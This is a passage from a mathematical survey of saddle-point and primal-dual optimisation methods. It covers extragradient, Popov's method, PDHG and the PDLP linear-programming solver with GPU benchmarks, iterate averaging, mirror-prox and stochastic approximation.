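The total decrease in squared distance cannot exceed ‖z(0) − z*‖², so ‖F(z(t))‖² has a finite sum and F(z(t)) tends to zero. The bounded iterates therefore come arbitrarily close to some saddle point and, as with the continuous flow, converge to it because their distance to it never grows. The pauses that troubled Kose and Uzawa do not prevent convergence here, because the guaranteed decrease depends on ‖F(z)‖, which is zero only at a solution. How fast the last iterate converges without strong convexity is a harder question, which researchers settled only after 2019.

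The method needs a small change to handle constraints. After each of the two moves, it replaces the result with the nearest permitted point, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026).

### Popov's one-gradient version

Leonid Popov's method of 1980 saves one of the two gradients by reusing the one from the previous trial point:

w(t) = z(t) − ηF(w(t−1)),

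z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(w(t)).

Only F(w(t)) is new at each step. Eliminating z leaves a rule for the trial points alone:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η[F(w(t)) + (F(w(t)) − F(w(t−1)))].

The term in brackets is the current gradient plus its latest change, which is a discrete version of Kose's repair. Most papers now call this the optimistic gradient method, because it assumes that the gradient will change again by the same amount.

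With w(−1) = z(0) and η = 0.5, Popov's method reduces the distance to the saddle point of xy to 0.0076 of its initial value after 20 steps. The comparison favors Popov's method because 0.5 is its best step size for this function. At η = 0.1, it shrinks the distance at almost the same rate per step as extragradient, with half as many gradient evaluations. On xy, it diverges once η exceeds 1/√3, about 0.58, while extragradient converges for η below 1.

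| Method on xy, η = 0.5 | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 9.3 | 20 gradients |
| Implicit step | 0.107 | 20 equations to solve |
| Extragradient | 0.125 | 40 gradients |
| Popov's method | 0.0076 | 21 gradients |

Averaging the iterates is another repair, and the next section takes it up.

### What strong curvature buys

GDA does converge when f is strongly convex-concave, because the curvature pulls inward while the tangent steps push outward. The strengthened monotonicity inequality and the Lipschitz bound give

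‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖z − z*‖².

The term 2ημ represents the inward pull, and η²L² represents the outward push. The bound is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − 1/κ². At this step size, cutting the distance to a fraction ε of its starting value takes about 2κ² log(1/ε) steps.

A better proof could not reduce κ² to κ, because for f = μx²/2 + bxy − μy²/2, where L² = μ² + b², the inequality is an equality at every point, so no constant step size does better. The square comes from the interaction between the players. If b = 0, the problem splits into two separate minimisations, for which gradient descent needs only about κ log(1/ε) steps even in the worst case. With interaction, rotation forces GDA to take steps of order μ/L² instead of 1/L, and each short step moves only slightly closer to the saddle point.

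Extragradient removes most of the outward push, so it can take steps of order 1/L. To see the effect on the rate, return to the proof above and keep the part that monotonicity allowed it to drop. Under strong convexity-concavity that part contributes at least 2ημ‖w − z*‖² to the decrease. Since ‖z − z*‖² ≤ 2‖w − z*‖² + 2‖z − w‖²,

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖z − z*‖² − (1 − η²L² − 2ημ)‖z − w‖².

At η = 1/(4L) the last bracket is positive because μ ≤ L. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 1/(4κ), and the method needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps. In *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) note that the optimistic gradient method achieves the same order and that no method using only gradients can improve on that order for this class of problems.

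The difference is large even for a modest κ. For 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², the earlier example with κ of about 10, GDA diverges if η is above 0.198. At the best step size, η ≈ 0.099, GDA takes 1,389 steps to reduce the distance to the saddle point a thousandfold. Extragradient at η = 0.5 takes 39 steps, or 78 gradient evaluations.

### The Chambolle-Pock method

Many saddle-point problems have the form

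g(x) + yᵀAx − h(y),

where g and h are convex and simple enough that an implicit step on either alone has a formula, and only the matrix A couples the players. For these problems a cheaper look-ahead is available. Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock popularised it in 2011 with applications to imaging. The usual name is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), and Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient*, trace its first version to Zhu and Chan and note its close relation to the Arrow-Hurwicz method.

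Take the linear programme of minimising cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. Its Lagrangian is cᵀx + yᵀ(Ax − b), and one step of PDHG is

x′ = max{0, x − τ(c + Aᵀy)},

y′ = y + σ(A(2x′ − x) − b),

where τ and σ are the two step sizes and the maximum applies to each coordinate. The point 2x′ − x equals x′ + (x′ − x), which is where x would be if it repeated its last move. The multipliers y respond to this forecast. If they responded to x′ itself, the method would be alternating GDA, which goes round xy without converging.

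PDHG is an implicit step in disguise. Leave out the bounds on x for simplicity. Rearranging the two updates gives

F(z′) + P(z′ − z) = 0,

where P is the matrix with blocks I/τ and I/σ on the diagonal and −Aᵀ and −A off it. The ordinary implicit step has I/η in place of P. The distance argument for the implicit step carries over if squared length is measured by

‖x‖²/τ − 2yᵀAx + ‖y‖²/σ.

This is positive for every non-zero (x, y) exactly when τσ‖A‖² < 1, which is the method's step condition. Here ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. The factor 2 in the forecast makes P symmetric, and without that symmetry the expression would not define a distance. In *H-PDLP*, Lu and Tang (2026) use this interpretation to extend PDHG to problems outside its original form.

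PDHG's errors on xy shrink by a factor of √(1 − τσ) per step on average, or 0.866 at τ = σ = 0.5. They shrink at the same rate when minimising x subject to x = 1, so PDHG doesn't need the changes to objectives or constraints that Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa made for linear problems. Each step takes one multiplication by A and one by Aᵀ, half as many as an extragradient step.

### PDLP and its restarts

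Before PDHG, linear programmes were mostly solved with the simplex method, which moves between corners of the permitted region, or interior-point (barrier) methods, which move through its interior. Both factorise matrices, which becomes slow and takes a lot of memory on very large problems. PDHG only multiplies by A and Aᵀ, but plain PDHG is often too slow. Applegate and colleagues tested it on 383 linear programmes, obtained by dropping the whole-number requirements from problems in the MIPLIB 2017 collection. Within about 100,000 iterations, it solved 50 of them to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁸. Their enhanced version, PDLP, solved 283.

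Restarts are the most interesting of the enhancements. In a large problem, the strongly coupled variables limit the step size for all variables, including weakly coupled ones. Suppose ‖A‖ = 1, so that τ = σ = 0.9 is allowed, and consider a weakly coupled pair whose part of the problem is 0.1xy. Plain PDHG shrinks this pair's error by only 0.4% per step, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 1,700 steps. But the iterates circle the solution once every 70 steps, and their average over one turn is about 25 times closer to the solution than the starting point. Restarting from the average after each turn reduces the error by a factor of more than 10,000 in three turns, or 210 steps.

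Nobody knows the length of a turn in a real problem, and different parts turn at different speeds, so PDLP decides when to restart as it runs. It measures progress by the restricted gap over a ball around the current point, divided by the ball's radius. According to Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, a restart happens when one of three things occurs:

- the measure falls to a tenth of its value at the last restart;
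- it falls to nine-tenths of that value and then begins to rise;
- the current run accounts for half of all the iterations so far.

PDLP restarts from the last iterate or the average since the previous restart, whichever scores better.

For linear programmes, restarts guarantee linear convergence, meaning that the error falls by at least a constant factor every fixed number of steps. This holds even though a linear programme has μ = 0, because its normalised gap is sharp: over a bounded region, the gap is at least some constant times the distance to the set of solutions. Sharpness replaces the curvature that gives linear convergence in other problems. The constant can be so small, however, that the guarantee is of little practical use.

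PDLP also rescales the rows and columns of A so that their entries have similar sizes. It sets τ = η/ω and σ = ηω, and at each restart it adjusts the weight ω so that x and y have comparable distances left to travel. PDLP tries a larger η than the usual limit, which is set for the worst possible direction of movement. It then checks an inequality for the direction it actually took and retries with a smaller η if the inequality fails. Applegate and colleagues have no convergence proof for the whole combination, because the theory of restarts doesn't cover changing step sizes and weights.

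### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

In the 2021 tests, which allowed an hour per problem, PDLP left 49 of the 383 problems unsolved and SCS left 227. SCS is an open-source solver that also uses first-order steps but solves a linear system at each one. The commercial solver Gurobi beat PDLP on most problems, but PDLP had the advantage on size, finishing one artificial problem with a million nodes in 11 minutes while Gurobi's barrier method ran out of memory.

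Low accuracy is a practical problem for such solvers because a point that slightly violates the constraints may have a badly wrong cost. On a model of the Irish electricity grid, SCS with its default tolerance returned a cost more than 13% below the true optimum. The 2025 version of PDLP addresses this with feasibility polishing. Once the primal and dual values roughly agree, the solver drops the cost and runs PDHG on the constraints alone, starting from the current x. PDHG never moves farther from a solution, in its own measure of distance, so it ends near the start at a point that satisfies the constraints and has a similar cost. The solver does the same for the dual constraints.

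Applegate and colleagues tested this version on eleven linear programmes, the largest with 6.3 billion non-zero entries in A. Within six days per problem, PDLP solved eight to constraint errors below 10⁻⁸ and a relative gap below 1%. Without polishing, it solved two. Gurobi's barrier method solved three and exceeded a terabyte of memory on the other eight, and its two simplex methods solved three each, but Gurobi's target gap was far smaller. PDLP failed on a production-planning problem that the barrier method solved in 5.8 hours, and took 19 hours on a supply-chain problem that the barrier method solved in 2.5 hours. A distributed version has handled real problems with up to 92 billion non-zero entries, according to *On the Geometry and Refined Rate of Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (2023).

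The largest recent gains have come from graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to multiplying by A. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) reports that, for large models, PDHG iterations run roughly 40 times as fast on one GPU as on one ordinary processor. The newer GPU solvers cuPDLPx and H-PDLP also replace averaging with anchoring. They move twice as far as a PDHG step would, then mix in a shrinking share of the anchor, which is the point where the current run began. Each restart moves the anchor.

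Lu and Tang compared several solvers on 383 MIPLIB relaxations without presolve, the preliminary simplification that solvers normally apply. The mean below is a shifted geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow problems. Each failure is counted as taking the full time limit.

| Solver | Hardware | Solved | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDLP (Google OR-Tools) | CPU | 363 | 36.4 |
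| Gurobi, barrier | CPU | 361 | 13.8 |
| MOSEK, interior-point | CPU | 382 | 10.1 |
| cuPDLPx | GPU | 376 | 6.3 |
| H-PDLP | GPU | 379 | 5.6 |

The GPU solvers worked to a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and the others used their own default criteria, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is still informative. On ordinary processors PDLP was slower than the interior-point methods, and its successors' lead depends heavily on the hardware. MOSEK also solved more problems than either GPU solver at this tolerance. H-PDLP is mainly meant to detect problems that have no solution or no finite optimum. With presolve, it identified all 334 such problems in a new test set, compared with 277 for the OR-Tools version of PDLP.

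The newest comparison is in *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Baicev, Park and colleagues, December 1, 2026). Their solver, OSQP-LF, again uses PDHG as its basic step on linear programmes. It runs up to 16 versions in parallel, with different step-size rules and acceleration schemes, and stops when one finishes. On small problems this takes a GPU little extra time, because it reads A only once for all versions. On 992 MIPLIB relaxations at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, also without presolve, OSQP-LF solved 971 with a mean time of 4.7 seconds, cuPDLPx solved 949 with a mean of 7.3 seconds, and Gurobi's barrier method solved 926 with a mean of 9.6 seconds. On the largest problems the GPU has no room to run many versions at once, and OSQP-LF took 1.9 times as long as cuPDLPx on the 24 largest.

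By October 2026, according to Lu and Tang, the solvers Gurobi, COPT, FICO Xpress, NVIDIA's cuOpt and the open-source HiGHS all had GPU versions of PDLP-type methods. They offer these alongside the older methods, which fits the limits that Applegate and colleagues describe. In the worst case, the number of steps a first-order method needs grows with a power of the matrix's condition number, which can grow exponentially with the matrix's size even when every entry is zero or one. Applegate and colleagues therefore expect first-order methods never to replace factorisation completely.

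## 1977 to 2011: Averaging the iterates, with exact and with noisy gradients

The average of the iterates can converge to a saddle point even when the iterates do not. Ronald Bruck proved a theorem of this kind for monotone operators in 1977, and Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved one for gradient steps on convex-concave functions in 1978.

For f(x, y) = xy, a short calculation shows why. Each GDA step moves z by −ηF(z), so after T steps the total displacement z(T) − z(0) is −η times the sum of F(z(0)), …, F(z(T−1)). Here F is linear, so that sum equals T·F(z̄), where z̄ is the average of the T points. F also does nothing but rotate, so F(z̄) is exactly as long as z̄. Therefore

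‖z̄‖ = ‖z(T) − z(0)‖/(ηT).

If the iterates stay in a bounded region, the right-hand side shrinks to 0 as T grows.

On the whole plane with a constant step size η, the iterates do not stay in a bounded set. At η = 0.5, starting at distance 1 from the saddle point, the iterate is about 70,000 away after 100 steps and the average is about 1,400 away, and both distances keep growing.

Shorter steps bring the average close to the saddle point. If T is fixed in advance and η = 1/√T, the distance grows over the whole run by a factor of (1 + 1/T)^(T/2), which is below 1.65 for every T, so the average ends within 2.65/√T of the saddle point. The last iterate is still farther away than the first. Bruck's theorem uses steps that shrink during the run, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and weights each iterate by its step size. On xy, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 +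 η², so the iterates stay bounded exactly when the squared step sizes have a finite sum.

### The basic bound

For a general convex-concave f, inequalities replace the exact formula. Suppose x and y range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Let D be the largest distance between two permitted pairs (x, y), and let G be an upper bound on ‖F‖. After each GDA step, the method replaces the result with the nearest permitted pair.

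Compare the run with any permitted pair u = (x′, y′). Moving to the nearest permitted point never increases the distance to u, so

‖z(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖z(t) − u‖² − 2η⟨F(z(t)), z(t) − u⟩ + η²G².

Solve this for the inner product and average over the T steps. The squared distances cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last, which leaves

average of ⟨F(z(t)), z(t) − u⟩ ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Convexity now enters twice. The tangent inequalities give

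f(x(t), y′) − f(x′, y(t)) ≤ ⟨F(z(t)), z(t) − u⟩

at each step. Then, because f is convex in x and concave in y, its values at the averaged point (x̄, ȳ) satisfy

f(x̄, y′) − f(x′, ȳ) ≤ average of f(x(t), y′) − f(x′, y(t)).

All of this holds for every u, including the pair of best replies to x̄ and ȳ, so

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The choice η = D/(G√T) balances the two terms and gives

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ DG/√T.

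In matching pennies, where f = xy with both variables between −1 and 1, D² = 8 and G² = 2, so the bound is 4/√T. With 10,000 steps of size 0.02, the average has a gap of at most 0.04. But if the run starts at (1, 0), every iterate has a gap of at least 1, because a step that stays inside the box increases the distance from the origin, and a step that would leave the box ends with a coordinate at 1 or −1. The box stops the iterates from diverging, but Shugart and Altschuler point out that they keep cycling inside it.

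The proof does not use the Lipschitz constant, so it also covers functions with kinks, where a subgradient (the slope of any supporting line or plane) replaces the gradient. For such functions the order √T cannot be improved in general, because a method that uses only values and subgradients needs at least on the order of 1/ε² evaluations to reach accuracy ε when the number of variables is at least 1/ε².

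### Lagrangians and the size of the multipliers

The bound does not apply directly to a Lagrangian, because the multipliers can be arbitrarily large, which makes D infinite. In *Subgradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems*, Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), who were interested in decentralised network protocols, used Slater's condition to limit the multipliers in advance.

Suppose some point x̃ satisfies every inequality constraint with room to spare, so that gᵢ(x̃) ≤ −γ for some γ > 0. If λ* is an optimal list of multipliers, the best cost is at most ℒ(x̃, λ*), which is at most c(x̃) − γΣλᵢ*. Hence

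Σλᵢ* ≤ (c(x̃) − q)/γ,

where q is the best cost or any lower bound on it, such as the dual value at a trial list of multipliers. For minimising x²/2 subject to x ≥ 1, the point x̃ = 2 has γ = 1 and cost 2, and λ = 0 gives q = 0. The multiplier is therefore at most 2. Its true value is 1.

Call this limit B. The method runs GDA with projections and keeps the multipliers within length B + r, for some r > 0. The extra r ensures that a small gap implies small constraint violations. Suppose the averaged pair has gap ε. Comparing x̄ with the optimal x*, and the averaged multipliers with λ* plus a vector of length r in the direction of the violated constraints, shows that the gap is at least r times the size of the violation, so x̄ violates the constraints by at most ε/r. Comparing with zero multipliers shows that the objective value at x̄ exceeds the optimum by at most ε. Nedić and Ozdaglar prove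 bounds of this type for a constant step size η, with an error that falls like 1/T until it reaches a floor proportional to η.

Averaging also makes Uzawa's method work on linear problems. Take the cost x with the constraint x = 1, and let x range from 0 to 2. The exact minimiser of x + λ(x − 1) is 0 when λ is above −1 and 2 when λ is below it, so x(t) jumps between the endpoints without converging. Since each step changes λ by η(x(t) − 1), the average of x(t) − 1 over T steps is (λ(T) − λ(0))/(ηT), which goes to 0 as T grows because λ stays near −1. A companion report, *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007), bounds the cost and constraint violation of such averages. The bounds hold at every iteration, so a user can base a stopping rule on them.

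Mateos-Núñez and Cortés (2015), in *Distributed saddle-point subgradient algorithms with Laplacian averaging*, extended the approach to networks of agents with shared constraints. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multipliers, updates it with local subgradients and moves it toward its neighbours' copies.

### Mirror-prox

The term ηG²/2 in the basic bound is the price of GDA's outward drift, and it forces η down to order 1/√T. Extragradient removes it. Write w for the trial point and z′ for the new point, as before. The earlier calculation, with an arbitrary u in place of the saddle point, gives

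2η⟨F(w), w − u⟩ ≤ ‖z − u‖² − ‖z′ − u‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖w − z‖².

The same inequality holds when both moves end with a projection. For ηL ≤ 1 the last term only helps, and the squared distances again cancel in the sum. With η = 1/L, the average w̄ of the trial points satisfies

gap(w̄) ≤ LD²/(2T).

For matching pennies this is 4/T. A guaranteed gap of 0.01 takes 400 steps, or 800 gradients, whereas the GDA bound requires 160,000.

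Nemirovski (2004) proved this rate in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* and believed it was new even for Korpelevich's original 1976 method. The same proof works on unbounded problems with a restricted gap, because D only has to bound the distance from the starting point to the competitors u. Nemirovski also treated operators between the bounded and Lipschitz cases. If ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ grows at most like ‖z − w‖ to the power s, with s between 0 and 1, the rate is of order T^(−(1+s)/2), which ranges from 1/√T for a bounded F (s = 0) to 1/T for a Lipschitz F (s = 1).

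The method is usually called mirror-prox, after a generalisation that replaces squared distance with a measure suited to the permitted set. For probabilities, the natural measure comes from entropy. Each update then multiplies the probability pⱼ by e^(−ηFⱼ), where Fⱼ is the matching coordinate of F, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a matrix game with n moves per player and payments between −1 and 1, this gives an error of order (ln n)/T. The squared-distance version has ‖A‖ in place of ln n. ‖A‖ can be as large as n, whereas ln n is about 9 when n is 10,000.

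Uniform averaging can also slow convergence. The starting point keeps a weight of 1/T, so the average usually can't converge faster than 1/T even if the iterates do. On xy, for example, the extragradient iterates converge exponentially fast. Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb, in *Increasing Iterate Averaging for Solving Saddle-Point Problems*, note that in practice the iterates often converge much faster than their uniform average, and they give later iterates more weight.

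### Why 1/T is the limit

A problem that reveals its coordinates one at a time shows that no choice of steps or weights can improve the order. Let x and y each have n = T + 1 coordinates and length at most 1, let β = 1/√n, and take

f(x, y) = y₁(β − x₁) + y₂(x₁ − x₂) + … + yₙ(xₙ₋₁ − xₙ).

Here L is at most 2. Setting every xᵢ to β makes all the brackets zero, so this x* is a solution. Its length is 1.

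Suppose a method starts at zero and moves only along gradients it has computed. The first gradient changes only y₁. Once y₁ is nonzero, the next gradient can change x₁, which then allows y₂ to change, and so on. After T gradients, xₙ is still 0 in every iterate and therefore in any average of them. The n brackets add up to β − xₙ = β, so the vector they form has length at least β/√n = 1/(T + 1). The second player can choose y′ along that vector, and the first player can choose x*, which makes f zero. The gap is therefore at least 1/(T + 1), and mirror-prox matches this order.

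The example needs more coordinates than steps, and it covers only methods that combine the gradients they have seen. Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel (2008), in *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm*, cite a more general result from Nemirovski and Yudin's 1983 book. On the unit ball in high dimension, no method that learns about F only through noisy queries can guarantee an error below the order of

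L/T + σ/√T.

The second term is statistical. To minimise εx or −εx over [−1, 1], a method has to determine the sign of the slope. The average of T noisy gradients has an error of about σ/√T, so it does not reliably give the sign when ε is smaller than that.

### Robbins and Monro's steps, and following the flow

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had started the theory of noisy iterations in 1951, with a method for finding where a function is zero from noisy readings of its value. For GDA with a stochastic oracle, the iteration is

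z(t+1) = z(t) − η(t)(F(z(t)) + ζ(t)),

and their rule for the step sizes is that η(0) + η(1) + … is infinite while η(0)² + η(1)² + … is finite. Steps of 1/(t + 1) qualify.

The ODE method, named after the ordinary differential equation that defines the flow, explains the rule. It treats step t as lasting η(t) units of time. Because the sum of the η(t) is infinite, the iterates can travel for an unlimited time and so can reach a solution from any distance. Over a stretch of fixed duration late in the run, the iterates differ from the flow dz/dt = −F(z) because of finite steps and noise. The error from finite steps is small because the steps are small. The noise adds up to a sum of terms η(t)ζ(t), whose variance is at most σ² times the sum of η(t)² over the stretch. This variance tends to 0 because the full sum of squares is finite. The iterates therefore follow the flow more and more closely,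 and they approach a solution if the flow does.

Lee and colleagues use a precise version, the Borkar-Meyn theorem, to prove that GTD2 and their own variants converge. Besides the step rule, a Lipschitz F and noise whose variance grows at most quadratically with ‖z‖, the theorem has two requirements on the flow:

- A single stationary point must be stable and attract every path.
- The flow must also pull inward at very large distances. Formally, F(cz)/c must have a limit as c grows, and the flow that follows this limit must be stable at the origin and draw nearby paths to it.

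The second condition keeps the noisy iterates bounded. If both conditions hold, the iterates converge to the stationary point with probability one. The Lagrangian x²/2 + λ(x − 1) satisfies both, since its flow spirals into (1, −1) and the large-scale flow has the same eigenvalues.

The function xy does not, because its flow circles. With noise, the expected squared distance changes from E to (1 + η²)E plus η² times the noise variance, so it never falls under any step rule. The average still converges. Weight each iterate by its step size, and the formula from the start of this section becomes

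F(z̄) = (z(0) − z(T) − Σ η(t)ζ(t)) / Σ η(t).

Robbins and Monro's conditions keep the expected squared length of the numerator bounded while the denominator grows without limit.

### Robust stochastic approximation

Convergence with probability one can still be slow. *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) shows how slow it can be with the classical steps. One example is minimising x²/10 between −1 and 1, starting from x = 1, without noise. With steps of 1/t, x is still about 0.014 after a billion steps, though the paper gives a slightly higher figure, above 0.015. With steps of 5/t, the first step lands on the solution. The right constant depends on the curvature, which users rarely know. For x⁴, the distance to the solution shrinks only like 1/√(ln t).

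Their remedy is to take longer steps, of order 1/√T, and return the average of the iterates. The long steps make good progress but leave the iterates noisy, and averaging reduces the noise. Nemirovski and Yudin had combined long steps with averaging in 1978. A badly chosen step-size constant does limited harm, because a step size wrong by a factor of θ worsens the bound by a factor of at most about θ.

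For saddle points, the gap makes the noise harder to handle. In the basic proof, noise adds the term −⟨ζ(t), z(t) − u⟩ at each step. For a fixed u this term has mean zero, but the gap involves the best replies to the final average, and those depend on the noise. Nemirovski and colleagues get round this by imagining a second run v(t), which starts at the same point and takes projected steps along the noise alone, from v(t) toward v(t) + ηζ(t). They split the term into

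−⟨ζ(t), z(t) − v(t)⟩ − ⟨ζ(t), v(t) − u⟩.

The first part has mean zero, because the oracle draws ζ(t) after both points are fixed. The second part obeys the same cancelling argument as the basic proof, for every u at once. For projected GDA this leads to

expected gap ≤ D²/(ηT) + η(G²/2 + σ²),

and the best η gives D√(2G² + 4σ²)/√T. Nobody ever has to compute the second run. If very large errors in the oracle are rare enough, the probability of missing the bound by a given factor also falls exponentially with that factor.

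### A random sample of a matrix game

The same paper deliberately adds noise to reduce the computation per step. In a matrix game, player one's gradient is Aq, a mixture of the columns of A with weights q. A single column drawn at random with probabilities q equals Aq on average, and player two can likewise draw one row. Each step then reads one row and one column instead of the whole matrix. For a fixed relative accuracy ρ, the method reads on the order of (n ln n)/ρ² of the n² entries, a fraction that tends to zero as n grows. A deterministic method that guarantees a relative accuracy of 0.1 must, in the worst case, read a number of rows or columns proportional to n. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan had found a similar randomised algorithm in 1995.

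Nemirovski and colleagues tested this on games with 10,000 moves per player. In one game, the payment for moves i and j was proportional to |i − j| + 1, and the starting point had a gap of 0.5. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Steps | Gap, entropy version | Seconds | Gap, Euclidean version | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0127 | 0.7 | 0.0102 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 7.3 | 0.0033 | 17.6 |
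| 2,000 | 0.0017 | 13.8 | 0.0026 | 36.7 |

The first 100 steps used at most 2% of the table and removed about 97% of the gap. Computing one exact gradient in Matlab took between 10 and 35 seconds, depending on the game. Between 100 and 2,000 steps, the gap shrank by a factor of 7.6, compared with the factor of 4.5 that a 1/√T rate would give. Progress on the hardest game in the set was closer to that rate. The entropy version reduced the gap there from 0.138 to 0.053 after 100 steps and to 0.014 after 2,000.

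The other experiments were minimisation problems with random data. They compared the entropy version with sample average approximation, which draws all its samples first and then solves the averaged problem with a deterministic algorithm. On a problem of adding capacity to a telecommunications network, with 4,000 samples, the entropy version took 23 seconds to find a solution with an expected 9.92 unserved requests. Sample average approximation took 849 seconds and reached 9.88. This small difference may be due to chance, because over 100 repetitions with 2,000 samples the two means differed by only 0.002, while results varied by about 0.2 from run to run.

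### Stochastic mirror-prox and the value of batches

Robust stochastic approximation has an error of order D(G + σ)/√T, so it stays slow even when the noise is tiny. Juditsky and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2011, ran mirror-prox with a stochastic oracle and separated the two sources of error. Each step queries the oracle at the current point and again at the trial point, and the method returns the average of the trial points. For a Lipschitz F, the step size is the smaller of 1/(√3·L) and a multiple of D/(σ√T), and the expected gap is of order

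LD²/T + σD/√T.

This matches the lower bound in both terms. When σ is small, the first term dominates early in the run, so the method converges as fast as it would with exact gradients until the error reaches the level of the noise.

The bound also shows when larger batches help. Averaging m samples per query replaces σ with σ/√m. If the total number of samples is N = mT, leaving aside the factor of 2 for the two queries, the error is of order

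LD²m/N + σD/√N.

The noise term depends only on N, so for a fixed number of samples a larger batch never improves the bound. It does reduce the number of steps, and the bound at most doubles as long as the first term stays below the second, which holds for m up to about σ√N/(LD). Suppose σ = LD and N = 10,000. In units of LD², the bound is 0.0101 after 10,000 steps with single samples, and 0.02 after 100 steps with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it rises to 0.11, because ten steps are too few even without noise. Larger batches are therefore useful when a computer can process the samples in parallel, or when each step has a large fixed overhead.

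Juditsky and colleagues give an example with a fixed amount of computation per step. They choose a weighted mixture of n given matrices to make its largest eigenvalue as small as possible. Each matrix consists of blocks of size p, and every step decomposes the blocks into eigenvectors, which takes on the order of p³ operations per block. They make the batch just large enough for the sampling to take about as long as the decomposition. A step then takes the same order of time as with a single sample, but has less noise.

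The separation also holds within one problem. Suppose some constraints are smooth and known exactly, while others are noisy or have kinks. With suitable scaling, violations of the first group fall like 1/T and those of the second like 1/√T.

### Averaging neural networks

All these guarantees depend on the two uses of convexity in the basic proof, and neither is valid for neural networks. Consider a network that maps an input u to a·tanh(bu), with weights a and b. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) define the same function, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. If training cycles through both settings, the average can be useless even though both networks are good. Keeping all the visited networks and picking one at random avoids averaging the weights, but the proof still uses the tangent inequality, which requires f to be convex in the weights.

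Shugart and Altschuler accordingly call the averaged iterates of generative adversarial networks "nonsensical models", but that is not true of every kind of average. According to *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Optimism and Anchoring* (2019), users of these networks take either the last iterate or an exponential average, which counts recent iterates most heavily. An average over a stretch in which the network's weights change little can smooth out noise without mixing incompatible networks. But an average that short also cycles with the iterates.

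## 1998 to 2026: When the continuous motion converges, and how fast

Large networks brought engineers back to the continuous flow. In a communication network, many senders share links of limited capacity, and no single computer knows every sender's needs and every link's load. In 1998 Frank Kelly and colleagues treated congestion control as an optimisation problem, in which the sending rates x should maximise total utility without overloading any link. With a multiplier λⱼ for each link, the primal-dual gradient flow is

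dxᵢ/dt = Uᵢ′(xᵢ) − (sum of the multipliers on sender i's route),

dλⱼ/dt = (load on link j) − (capacity of link j), or 0 if λⱼ = 0 and the link has capacity to spare,

where Uᵢ is sender i's utility. Each sender needs only the total price along its own route, and each link needs only its own load. Arrow and Hurwicz had imagined the same division of labour between managers and price authorities. A link does not even have to compute its price. Its queue grows at exactly the rate by which load exceeds capacity and cannot fall below zero, so the length of the queue can serve as λⱼ.

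Kelly and colleagues let one side adjust gradually while the other responded at once. In 2010 Diego Feijer and Fernando Paganini analysed the full flow, in which senders and links both adjust gradually. The same approach suits power grids, because the grid's frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, so every generator can measure the imbalance locally. Li, Zhu and Nagahara (2026) name congestion control and frequency regulation as two of the flow's main uses in *A Common Lyapunov Matrix Approach to the Exponential Stability of Augmented Primal-Dual*. In such systems the flow runs all the time, so its speed and its response to disturbances matter as much as where it converges.

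### Multipliers that stop at zero

The rule that keeps multipliers nonnegative makes the velocity discontinuous. *Asymptotic convergence of constrained primal-dual dynamics* (Cherukuri, Mallada and Cortés, 2015) gives an example equivalent to minimising (x − 5)² subject to x² ≤ 1, with its saddle point at x = 1, λ = 4. At x = 0.5, the multiplier falls at speed 0.75 whenever λ > 0 and stops when λ reaches 0.

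This jump may invalidate the limit-point proof of convergence for strictly convex costs. The proof requires that nearby starting points give nearby paths, and the standard theorems establish this only for continuous velocities.

Feijer and Paganini modelled the flow as a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between modes. Each mode corresponds to one set of multipliers staying at zero. They applied a convergence theorem for such systems, but Cherukuri and colleagues showed that the theorem does not cover this case. It requires paths that start close together to switch modes at nearly the same times. In the example, the path starting at x = 0.5 and λ ≈ 0.024 touches λ = 0 only at the instant x reaches 1, and λ then rises again, so the path never switches modes. A path with a slightly smaller starting λ reaches λ = 0 earlier and stays there until x reaches 1, so it switches twice.

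The two paths stay close, and only their modes differ. Cherukuri and colleagues therefore dropped the modes and used Carathéodory solutions, which are continuous paths that obey the velocity rule except on a set of times with total length zero. The rule at zero amounts to projecting the velocity onto the permitted directions, and existing theorems on projected systems show that solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting point. Those theorems assume a Lipschitz velocity, which curved constraints may not give over the whole space. But the distance to a saddle point never grows, so a path stays inside a known ball, and changing F outside that ball does not affect the path. Cherukuri and colleagues thus recovered Feijer and Paganini's result that the flow converges from every permitted starting point if the cost is strictly convex, the constraints are convex and Slater's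 condition holds.

Qu and Li (2018), in *On the Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics*, removed the jump itself by using an augmented Lagrangian for inequalities. For a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 and a penalty ρ > 0, the multiplier follows

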